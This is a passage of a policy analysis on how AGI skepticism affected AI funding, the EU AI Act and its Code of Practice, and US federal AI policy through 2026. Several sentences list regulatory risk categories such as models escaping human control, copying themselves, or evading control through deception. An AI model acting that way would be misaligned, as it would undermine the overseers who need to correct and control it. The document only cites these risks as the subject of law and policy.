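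Sacks is right that such a network exists and has money. The Founders Pledge grants support polling, a newsroom and what the group calls "coordinated messaging across pro-safety organizations". Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that in October a non-profit close to the AI safety movement announced $10 million for journalism about AI. Anthropic is also paying a political group that campaigns for rules Anthropic supports.

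But the money on the other side is at least comparable, as the table shows. The figures cover different periods and purposes, so they can't be added up.

| Source or recipient | Aim | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation, one national framework | $80.8 million raised by its super PACs; over $140 million claimed with affiliates |
| Public First Action | Stronger safeguards | $20 million from Anthropic; $30 million from undisclosed donors |
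| Humanity AI | Public say over AI, present harms | $500 million pledged over five years |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research | Control of advanced AI | $36 million |
| Non-profit close to the safety movement | Journalism about AI | $10 million |

Leading the Future claims an election fundraising total nearly three times what the tracker records for Public First Action. Meta, a third political force, had put $65 million into two committees that were still dormant when *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* counted them. Sacks's case is stronger for philanthropy, because these figures leave out most of the grants Coefficient Giving and others have made over the years. Even so, the largest single commitment in the table comes from foundations concerned with present harms, whose grantees include some of the best-known critics of "doomers".

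Even a very large budget wouldn't prove that money created the fear of AI. Amodei's warnings could hurt sales at his own company, and Trump has asked why executives would seek rules that might cripple their businesses. Much of the public's anger about AI also concerns things other than extinction. Seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their own area, according to a Gallup survey cited by Newsweek, and people can object to a data centre's electricity use without having heard of superintelligence. Hostility to AI would therefore exist without the safety funders, though their money may well have helped warnings about extinction reach more people.

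Like Hanna and Bender's argument about companies that promote AGI, Sacks's charge concerns motives and leaves open whether the warnings are true.

### Has a skeptical argument changed any grant?

No funder in this dispute is on record as saying it changed a grant because it came to doubt AGI. The records show funders acting for other reasons.

The campaign against regulation is the clearest example, because some of its biggest donors are the opposite of skeptics. Brockman, who thinks Astra may already qualify as AGI, is paying for a campaign to keep regulation light. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, says the group is building a bench of "pro-innovation champions", according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Skepticism didn't produce these donations, though a donor who thought AGI was a myth might oppose the same laws.

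Voters are the most likely reason Leading the Future changed its behaviour. It pulled back from contested races as anger over data centres and jobs grew. In mid-October it began running advertisements through Building the Future, a new arm that supports data centres.

On the safety side, the grant to the MINT Lab shows that a fund focused on humanity's survival will pay for work that spans the two research communities. The grant is weak evidence that skeptics influence funding, because the lab studies AI that acts without close supervision, which already worries the safety community. Humanity AI funds skeptics but does not mention their doubts about AGI as a reason.

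Skepticism could also influence funding without leaving a record, because a programme officer who thinks AGI is a sales pitch may never propose a grant to study it. That could help explain why large foundations with broad missions have left so much of the research on catastrophic risk to newer donors. The same pattern would appear if those foundations preferred to fund causes they already knew, so this explanation remains a guess.

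STABL, the new non-profit behind the normal technology view, could provide better evidence, but it remains unclear who funds it. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience "the most neglected component" of defence against AI risks. Effective altruists often look for neglected problems, so the phrase might appeal to donors who fund AI safety. If a funder of alignment research turned out to support STABL, and said that the case for slow diffusion had changed its priorities, that would be a documented example of the normal technology view influencing funding. Support from a foundation that already funded work on institutions would be much weaker evidence.

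## How did these arguments shape the EU AI Act and its application?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, about a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft followed the pattern of EU product-safety law, which starts from what a product is for. It banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by governments, and put duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants or judges loan applications. General-purpose models, which can do many tasks and have no set purpose, fell outside the high-risk category. *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023) explains that developers of these models would have had to comply only if they significantly adapted a model for a high-risk use.

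People could support that design without having an opinion about AGI. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev's summary, Bakiner studied 302 responses to the draft and found conflicting ideas about what AI is and how far the law should guide it.

The draft then went to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments. The two amend a proposal separately, then negotiate a joint text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues. General-purpose models became the main point of disagreement in those talks.

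### An early alliance

By May 2022 the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, was campaigning to bring general-purpose models into the law. Its paper *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) argues almost entirely from ordinary harms and does not mention AGI or extinction. Its examples include anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, systems that revealed personal data, and a chatbot that told a person to commit suicide. It also borrows an economic argument from ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI, that if the law ignored developers, small European companies would have to answer for mostly American models that they could not fully understand.

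Its observation that general-purpose systems "often exhibit behaviors that surprise even their own developers" does connect with worries about advanced AI. GPT-3, for example, was trained on language but turned out to be able to write simple programs. People who fear biased software and people who fear losing control of machines can both conclude that such a model needs testing before release. The institute proposed that an independent assessor check each developer's documents and quality controls.

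In a Euractiv opinion article the same month, Risto Uuk of the institute and Kris Shrishak asked the EU to "explicitly assign responsibility to the developers" (Open Future, *Future of Life Institute’s op-ed on GPAI*, 2022). Shrishak, a fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, later became one of the most prominent critics of AGI claims in Brussels.

In October 2022, ten organisations sent Parliament a joint letter, *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (Access Now, Future of Life Institute and colleagues, 2022). Most were digital rights groups, such as European Digital Rights and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. The signatories wanted developers of general-purpose systems to meet all the high-risk requirements, including risk management, data governance and accuracy testing. Companies using the systems would keep the duties they were better placed to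 meet, such as human oversight. The letter describes a "trend towards more general and capable systems" as unmistakable, a claim that someone expecting AGI would endorse, but its examples of harm are again bias, extremist content and leaked data.

The best-known argument from present harms came in April 2023 from Timnit Gebru, Alex Hanna, the AI Now Institute's Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, and others, with 57 further signatories by the Mozilla Foundation's count. They argued that developers make choices about data and design that nobody can undo later. For example, a model that has memorised people's medical documents carries them into every product built on it. They concluded that developers should face scrutiny throughout a model's life, and that a disclaimer should not exempt them. The Council's version of the Act would have exempted developers whose instructions ruled out all high-risk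 uses, unless they had good reason to expect misuse.

Gebru and the Future of Life Institute wanted the same change to the AI Act, even though she and her "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors had attacked the institute's pause letter only weeks earlier. Their dispute over "powerful digital minds" didn't prevent this agreement, because Gebru could support the amendment without accepting the letter's account of the future.

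The two groups' reasons did affect the details of their proposals. Both wanted a broad definition of general-purpose AI, but the April 2023 brief said it should include mundane statistical models that could help allocate welfare benefits. By July 2023 the institute wanted it to cover systems able to plan ahead or make dangerous chemicals. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) added warnings about chemical, biological and cyber weapons to the earlier arguments about bias and democracy. It also asked developers to check who their customers were and how they used a model, as banks do. Gebru's group was more worried about evaluation turning into a "superficial checkbox exercise", and wanted civil society and independent researchers to help decide what evaluators should look for.

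In June 2023 Parliament voted for specific duties on developers of foundation models, another name for general-purpose models. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes legislators as surprised by ChatGPT's popularity, and such a widely used product probably persuaded them more than any policy brief. But ChatGPT doesn't explain how the subject entered the negotiations, because the Council was already discussing an article on general-purpose systems in early 2022 and several parliamentary committees had suggested amendments. Advocates already had arguments and draft clauses to offer when ChatGPT prompted legislators to look for them.

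### France, Germany and Italy push back

On June 30, 2023, two weeks after Parliament's vote, more than 150 executives published a letter opposing the new duties. Signatories included Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and the heads of Renault and Siemens. They warned of a "critical productivity gap" between Europe and the United States, according to Fortune (2023). Cédric O, France's former digital minister, helped organise the letter. He was advising the French start-up Mistral AI and held shares in it.

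Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, gives the fullest account of what followed. Mistral had 22 employees and was months old, but its representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department and dined with President Emmanuel Macron. Another guest at the dinner, the founder of the start-up Dust, wrote that he had said something one week and seen "the highest instance of the state" announce a policy based on it the next. In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November. In its lobbying papers, the company argued that the law should regulate applications of AI but not models, and the German government adopted that position.

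The trilogue broke down on November 10, when France, Germany and Italy refused to accept binding rules for foundation models. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that their informal paper instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing what a model does and how it performs. TechInformed quotes the paper's main argument, that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself".

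Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, made the same argument in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduces. He compared foundation models to the programming language C, which people can use to write malware. Governments ban the malware but not the language, and he wrote that nothing in the models' behaviour justified treating them differently.

That is a deflationary view of AI, and Mensch is also an AGI skeptic. In an April 2024 interview with the New York Times, he called the fascination with AGI "very religious" and said that, as an atheist, he didn't believe in it (Hogg, *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*, 2024). A skeptic was therefore close to the centre of the campaign to weaken the Act. But the comparison with C depends on models having no risks of their own, which many skeptics denied, and not on AGI being impossible.

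Shrishak was one of them. In *Not regulating AI should be out of the question* (Shrishak, 2023), he pointed out that Mistral had released a model with no moderation, and that within days people had shown it would give detailed instructions for ethnic cleansing. He also argued that a health provider whose chatbot gave patients false advice could not fix the fault without access to the developer's data. Jascha Bareis, who studies how governments adopt industry narratives about AI, argued similarly in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). He denied that any of the big technology companies' inventions deserved to be called a social revolution, and he called strict regulation of foundation models pivotal because their flaws spread into every application. Amnesty International also criticised the three governments, citing fundamental rights.

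People worried about advanced AI agreed with them. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed two open letters for binding rules, and so did Gary Marcus. The letters argued that only developers know a model's training data, safeguards and likely weaknesses, and that the rules would cover fewer than 20 companies worldwide. Marcus listed what would be left uncovered if the law failed: misinformation, cybercrime, bioweapons, bias, and "runaway AI, if it’s really a thing" (Marcus, *Give me compromise, or give me chaos*). He could support the same rules as Hinton without deciding whether runaway AI is a real risk.

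LeCun and Marcus signed opposing letters, though both doubt that language models lead to AGI. The dispute was therefore less about AGI than The Innovator's *The EU AI Act's Endgame* makes it look. The article accurately describes a split among the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, with LeCun on one side and Bengio and Hinton on the other.

Commercial interest explains the three governments' position better. Fortune (2023) noted that Germany was an enthusiastic backer of Aleph Alpha and that O was a close ally of Macron. O's record also counts against belief as an explanation. As a minister in 2022, he said "we need more regulation", even if Europe ended up with a different framework from America's. By October 2023 he was warning that the Act "could kill Mistral", according to VentureBeat. The release of ChatGPT in between might have changed his mind, but it would be an odd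 reason to want less regulation of the models behind it.

O's role also caused controversy in France. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the country's public ethics body had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government. A senator accused him of a conflict of interest. The digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, denied any wrongdoing and said the ethics body existed to prevent such conflicts, PYMNTS reported.

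The governments may still have sincerely believed that Europe needed its own AI companies. A country that depends on American models has less say over how they work, and a minister could reasonably worry about that. The claim that the rules would ruin European AI companies was weaker. An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023) estimated that compliance would cost roughly 1% of total development costs for models below the level of GPT-4.

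The public did not share the governments' reluctance. *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (Davies, 2023) reports a YouGov poll of 1,000 people in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, in which more than two-thirds supported regulating foundation models. Control AI, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, commissioned the poll, so the choice of questions deserves some caution.

### The December 2023 compromise

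The negotiators reached a deal on December 8, 2023, after a 36-hour final session. They kept binding rules but divided models into two tiers, an approach that Spain, which held the Council's presidency, had been promoting. All developers of general-purpose models would have to disclose information, and only developers of the most capable would have to assess and reduce risks. The main provisions in the final Act are these:

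| Provision | What it does | Whose demands it is closest to |
|---|---|---|
| Article 51 | Places a model in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes above 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training computation | Supporters of the two-tier compromise |
| Annex XIII | Lists what the Commission considers when it places a model in the upper tier itself: size, training data, computation, types of input and output, test results and autonomy, business users and individual users | Both communities |
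| Article 53 | Requires technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content | Critics of present harms, and the creative industries |
| Article 55 | Requires upper-tier developers to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity | People worried about advanced AI |

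Annex XIII matters because a model can be dangerous or very widely used even if it didn't take much computation to train. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. This test measures reach, so a fairly unintelligent model could meet it.

The Act calls the dangers of upper-tier models "systemic risk", and recital 110, part of the explanatory text before the articles, lists many examples. Some come directly from the literature on advanced AI: models that escape human control, copy themselves or train other models, and models that make it easier to build biological weapons or attack computer networks. Others resemble the concerns of Gebru's group, including harmful bias, discrimination, disinformation and damage to privacy. The list also includes major accidents and the disruption of critical sectors, but it doesn't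 mention AGI or extinction.

Recital 110 is the best evidence in the Act that both communities got some of what they wanted. A recital helps courts interpret the law but imposes no duty by itself. Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks, but the negotiators postponed deciding how much effort should go to discrimination compared with bioweapons.

Industry had good reason to be pleased with the final Act. Mensch told Le Monde that it was "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's founder also said the current version was fine. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the negotiators deleted most of the binding obligations Parliament had proposed, such as checks on fundamental rights, and left only transparency rules for most models. By the group's count, GPT-4 was the only system above the computation threshold in early 2024. Developers of open-source models got broad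 exemptions unless their models posed a systemic risk.

The alliance of 2022 and 2023 succeeded in bringing general-purpose models into the law, but its members did not benefit equally. They had asked for the full high-risk requirements to apply to every such model. In the final law, the demanding duties apply only to a handful of models, chosen for their capability. This addresses concerns about catastrophe much better than concerns about a mediocre model used in many hiring tools. Safety groups did not have to ask for the other duties to be dropped, because industry wanted as few companies as possible in the upper tier, and limiting it to the most capable models achieved that.

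Lawyers have debated whether the result still fits a law built around uses. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes the change as a move from "high" to "systemic" risk. *Technology neutrality as a way to future-proof regulation* finds that the special provisions for general-purpose models significantly improved the Act's scope and its ability to cope with new technology. This counts against the three governments' argument that regulating applications would be enough.

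### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short, so the Act provides for a code of practice to explain how developers can comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must show the Commission by other means that it meets its duties under the article. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting companies, academics and campaigners. Bengio, a scientist who takes the risk of extinction seriously, took a direct part in the drafting as one of the chairs.

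The final version came out on July 10, 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to upper-tier models. It requires their developers to assess four risks in every case:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

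The risks that every such developer must assess don't include discrimination, although recital 110 lists it beside the others. Earlier drafts had included large-scale discrimination, but the third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks for companies to consider. Civil society groups and some members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. In the final version, developers must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but they have more freedom to conclude that a model poses none.

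This decision supports the distraction argument better than any other in the Act's history. The drafters had a list of both kinds of danger but made only one kind compulsory. That kind includes loss of control, which many skeptics regard as fantasy.

Other explanations are at least as good. Discrimination usually depends on how an employer or a bank uses a model, and the Act's high-risk chapter was meant to deal with those uses. Lobbying may also have played a part. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Meta called the code's second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. It concludes that the big technology companies succeeded in weakening the code, and Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* quotes its finding that they "enjoyed structural advantages from early on". A company that wanted fewer duties had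 no particular reason to care which danger a deleted paragraph addressed. Broad rights assessments were easier to lobby against than tests for bioweapons risks, which several of the companies were already running under their own safety policies.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. LeCun still worked at Meta, but the company's stated reasons did not concern whether AGI was possible. Elon Musk's company xAI signed the safety chapter, accepting its commitments on loss of control and bioweapons. It rejected the other two chapters, which included the commitments most useful to artists who want to know whether a company has trained on their work.

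### Von der Leyen's forecast

In May 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told a conference on the EU budget that AI would come close to human reasoning "already next year" (The National, 2025). She said officials had expected this around 2050 when they negotiated the current budget.

Critics asked the Commission for her evidence and, after a lengthy process, got an answer. According to the letter they then wrote, reproduced in peberanek's *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), she had relied on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The letter calls these "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". It had 73 signatories when the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published it on November 10, 2025 (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). A week later it had more than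 200, according to Shrishak and Birhane's *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025).

The signatories asked the EU Commission President to retract her statement about AI, examine companies' claims about their products, and seek impartial scientific evidence (RTÉ, *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). They worried that repeating such claims could feed a speculative bubble, and that an institution that takes its facts from technology executives might be less able to regulate their companies.

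The challenge to von der Leyen is the clearest case in Europe of AGI skeptics confronting a senior official directly. Her forecast about "human reasoning" has held up better than the skeptics expected. The term is too vague to test, but AI systems did settle major open problems in mathematics in 2026. That doesn't justify her reliance on executives with something to sell, and the skeptics were right to ask for impartial evidence. By late 2026, though, such evidence might have supported a conclusion close to what the executives told her.

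She was also speaking about the budget, and she used the forecast to show how quickly priorities can change, not to argue for safety rules. Shrishak and Birhane find the same expectation in the AI Continent plan, where the Commission predicts that the next generation of frontier models will bring "a leap" in capabilities. The plan is meant to help Europe build more computing power and catch up. Amodei thinks that very capable AI is near and asks for stricter oversight, whereas the Commission took the same forecast mainly as a reason to invest.

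### The Digital Omnibus and the start of enforcement

On November 19, 2025, nine days after the scientists' letter, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology laws. The Act's high-risk rules, which cover hiring, credit and similar uses, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Commission wanted to delay them until technical standards and guidance were ready, but no later than December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The package would also have given companies more time to label content from AI systems already on sale. A separate part would have made it easier to train AI on personal data.

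The Commission's choice of what to delay matters more to the argument about skepticism than the exact dates. It proposed to postpone the part of the Act that deals most directly with present harms, but left the duties on general-purpose models in Articles 53 and 55 in place. Those duties had applied since August 2, 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Four months is too short to judge how the Commission will use these powers.

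The Commission said the rules on hiring software were delayed because the European standards bodies had fallen behind. Companies needed their standards to know what "accurate" or "robust" meant for a hiring tool, while developers of general-purpose models already had the code. The explanation is plausible, though the Commission could have issued interim guidance if it was determined to protect job applicants. Going ahead with the rules for frontier models while the hiring rules wait looks like the trade-off that people who make the distraction argument would expect, but nothing in the proposal suggests that worry about superintelligence took time away from the hiring rules.

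The delay weakens the best defence of the code. Leaving discrimination out of the four compulsory risks made sense if the high-risk chapter was about to cover it. If that chapter applies later, job applicants have less protection under both the code and the chapter until then.

### What moved the law

Skeptics of AGI took part at almost every stage, and the best-known of them mostly asked for more regulation. Shrishak campaigned with the Future of Life Institute in 2022, opposed France and Germany in 2023 and criticised von der Leyen's forecast in 2025. Gebru and Hanna supplied one of the main arguments for regulating general-purpose models. LeCun and Mensch wanted less regulation, but they based their case to governments on competitiveness and where risks arise, not on doubts about AGI. Mistral would have had the same interest in lighter rules even if both men had said AGI was five years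 away.

Lobbying is the best-supported explanation for the 2023 changes. Aleph Alpha published papers asking for rules on applications instead of models, its founder met the whole German cabinet, and Germany then adopted that position in writing. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) also documents a push by the large American companies, with support from major member states. The Observatory opposes corporate lobbying and has reason to stress its power, but the meetings and statements are on the public record.

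By 2025 the Commission itself was making the competitiveness argument. Mario Draghi's report on the European economy, which Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had commissioned, criticised the burden of EU technology rules in September 2024. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. Four months later the Commission proposed a similar delay for high-risk uses. Skepticism about AGI does not explain the delay well, since von der Leyen had just told an audience that human-level reasoning was a year away.

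Pressure from the United States is harder to assess. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Days after the Commission published the Omnibus, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to looser digital rules. If that pressure had been decisive, the Commission would probably have given up the rules on general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American companies. Instead it kept them and proposed to delay rules that also burden European banks, employers and manufacturers. That suggests European industry had more influence on this part of the package, although the proposals on personal data would help American developers too.

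## How has skepticism affected US federal policy?

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus testified to a Senate subcommittee on how to regulate AI. Marcus said "We're not that close to artificial general intelligence" and guessed that it might take 50 years (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). He still wanted a Cabinet-level organisation to oversee AI, an international agency, and safety evaluations before release, modelled on clinical trials.

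His reasons for a new agency did not depend on AGI. He said that AI posed many different risks and was moving too fast for existing agencies to handle without more expertise and coordination. Several of his examples were of systems that failed, including a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that didn't exist.

Altman, who was trying to build AGI, proposed licensing and testing for models above a certain level of capability. A skeptic who thought AGI was decades away agreed with him, as Gizmodo's *An AI Skeptic Agreed With Altman* reported. Montgomery disagreed with both, calling AI "just a tool" and asking for rules on particular uses rather than on the technology itself. France, Germany and Italy made a similar argument in Brussels that November.

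Marcus also pressed Altman harder than the senators did about the risk of human extinction. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Marcus told the senators that Altman's worst fear was not about jobs and that Altman had never told them what it was. Altman then said he feared that his industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

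### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It included both reporting requirements for the most capable models and civil rights provisions, and a different group had pressed for each.

The reporting duties applied to "dual-use foundation models". The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines these as models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. Developers had to tell the government what they were training, how they protected the finished model from theft, and how it performed in safety tests, but they did not need permission to train or release it. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duties covered models trained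 with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

The civil rights provisions covered far more of ordinary life but put less direct pressure on companies. The order directed the attorney general to report on AI in sentencing, parole and policing, the Labor Department to publish guidance on hiring by federal contractors, and the housing department to publish guidance on tenant screening. It only "encouraged" independent regulators, such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to act.

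Civil rights and labour groups campaigned for binding rules on the government's own use of AI. In 2022 the White House published a voluntary guide, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, with principles such as protection from algorithmic discrimination. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights, Tech Groups Call on Biden to Protect Public* (2023) describes an August letter asking Biden to make those principles binding on federal agencies. Signatories included the NAACP, Public Citizen and the research institute Data & Society. More than 60 organisations made the same demand in September, according to Axios (2023), and Democrats in Congress repeated it in a letter published by Senator Markey's office. The groups won part of what they wanted in March 2024, when the White House budget office, acting under Biden's executive order on AI, gave agencies until December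 to apply minimum safeguards to AI that affected people's rights or stop using it.

RAND, a think tank that does much of its research for the US government, is the best-documented influence on the reporting duties. Senator Ted Cruz collected the evidence in a hostile letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. The letter cites Politico's report that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section on frontier models. RAND said it had only made initial recommendations for some provisions. Coefficient Giving gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

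Cruz adds that the order contains all six recommendations a RAND official made to Congress in September 2023. This is weaker evidence of RAND's influence than the drafts are, because if RAND was already helping the White House by then, the testimony may have followed the draft order instead of inspiring it. Still, giving officials text before they settle on a rule is much stronger evidence of influence than only paying for staff in Washington.

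The public record shows no comparable role for AGI skeptics. The civil rights groups asked Biden to focus on "current and potential harms", a phrase people could endorse whatever they expected of AGI (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Letter to the White House on Forthcoming AI Executive Order*). Vice President Kamala Harris came closer to the skeptics' argument in London two days after Biden signed the executive order. She asked whether it was not "existential" for an elderly man to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. Harris wanted officials to count such harms alongside "threats to humanity as a whole", and she did not call those threats imaginary.

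The order is also evidence against the distraction argument, since its frontier provisions did not displace its civil rights provisions. A year later, the White House (2024) reported that agencies had completed all of the more than 100 actions due by then. That was the administration's own count, and many of the actions consisted of publishing guidance, which a new president could withdraw.

### The reversal of 2025

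Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Neither objection requires any doubt about AGI. Cruz had made a similar case in his letter, calling the order's safety standards "woke" and arguing that it protected established AI companies from competition. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

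In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Hanna and Bender share that suspicion, but Vance, unlike them, concluded that governments should regulate less.

The companies also changed what they asked for. In May 2025, Altman returned to the Senate for a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" and argued against rules that might slow the United States down (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*). Executives from Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD joined him in asking for a hands-off approach (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Altman had not become an AGI skeptic, having written in January that OpenAI was confident it knew how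 to build AGI.

The administration published its AI Action Plan in July. The plan treats AI as a race for global dominance, but it also says that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommends research on understanding and controlling models, government tests of frontier models for national security risks, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. People worried about advanced AI had been asking for all three. The plan also directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guide to managing AI risks. So although the administration rejected talk of catastrophe, tests of frontier models fared better than measures against present harms.

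The government's testing body survived in a similar way. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Seven months later Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it and $55 million for NIST's wider AI research, according to Fortune (2026).

### Sacks's claim about failed predictions

On August 9, 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5 to a disappointed reception, David Sacks wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong." Sacks was then the White House's lead adviser on AI. His argument ran roughly as follows:

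1. People who feared AGI expected a rapid takeoff, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave its rivals far behind.
2. Instead, the leading companies' models performed about equally well and kept overtaking one another.
3. So the predictions had failed, and AGI itself was overhyped.

Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful" and was now "effectively proven wrong". These are the clearest examples of White House officials using AGI skepticism to justify their approach.

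The second premise described the market fairly, but it doesn't support the conclusion. Several companies with equally capable models can each cause an accident, and competition gives them a reason to hurry. August 2025 was also too early to test *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of a takeoff, which placed the takeoff about two years later. By September 2026, Dario Amodei was citing "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI" as a reason for companies to slow down, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Amodei has his own interests in the matter, but that ability was central to the takeoff that Sacks said had not happened.

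The timing also makes it unlikely that this skepticism produced the policy. By August 2025, Trump had already repealed Biden's order and published the Action Plan, and his administration had backed a ban on state AI laws. Disappointment with GPT-5 gave officials a new argument for decisions they had made for other reasons.

### The moratorium and preemption

The ten-year moratorium on state AI rules reached the Senate in June 2025, after the House passed it. Cruz tied it to federal broadband money, so states that enforced AI laws could lose funds. He argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China win the AI race. Winning that race matters more to someone who expects it to lead to AGI, but Cruz's argument would also apply to ordinary commercial software.

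State officials from both parties objected, including 17 Republican governors. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the decisive senator. She negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it, saying Congress shouldn't stop states from protecting their residents until it had passed its own rules on children's safety and privacy. She also had a local reason. At the 2023 hearing she had complained that an OpenAI music program could imitate the country singer Garth Brooks, and Tennessee had since passed a law to protect performers' voices. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was smaller than that margin suggests, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they had clearly lost.

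Trump tried again to override state AI laws by executive order on December 11, 2025, after Congress had declined to add preemption to the annual defence act. A president can't cancel a state law by decree, so the order worked indirectly. Trump directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, and he threatened to withhold some of the states' broadband money. He also asked for a bill that would override state AI laws but spare those on child safety. The order claimed that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results.

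The table compares the reasons given in the main statements and proposals of 2025.

| Text or proposal | Competition with China or other rivals | Skeptical argument |
|---|---|---|
| Vance's speech in Paris | One reason among several | Large companies may promote safety rules for their own benefit |
| AI Action Plan | The main reason | None; it expects AI to bring a new industrial revolution |
| Cruz's case for the moratorium | A main reason, with the cost of differing state laws | None needed |
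| Sacks's post on X | A secondary reason | Rapid takeoff has not happened, and AGI is overhyped |
| December order on state laws | A main reason, with the cost of differing state laws | None |

Only Sacks's post relies on doubt about AGI, and it had no legal force.

### Early access to models and the action against Anthropic

In spring 2026 the administration came close to adopting the kind of control it had rejected. Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at hacking that officials began meeting AI companies about the danger. According to the advocacy group Encode AI, citing press reports, the White House considered an order requiring the government to test and approve such models before release. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said on television that companies might release future models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

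Trump then declined to sign. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, attributes this to lobbying by Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and by Sacks, who had left his White House post but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, also names Elon Musk and calls the order that eventually appeared "gutted". This is hard to describe as a victory for AGI skepticism, because Zuckerberg had named a division of his company Meta Superintelligence Labs, and four months later Musk supported Amodei's call for slower development.

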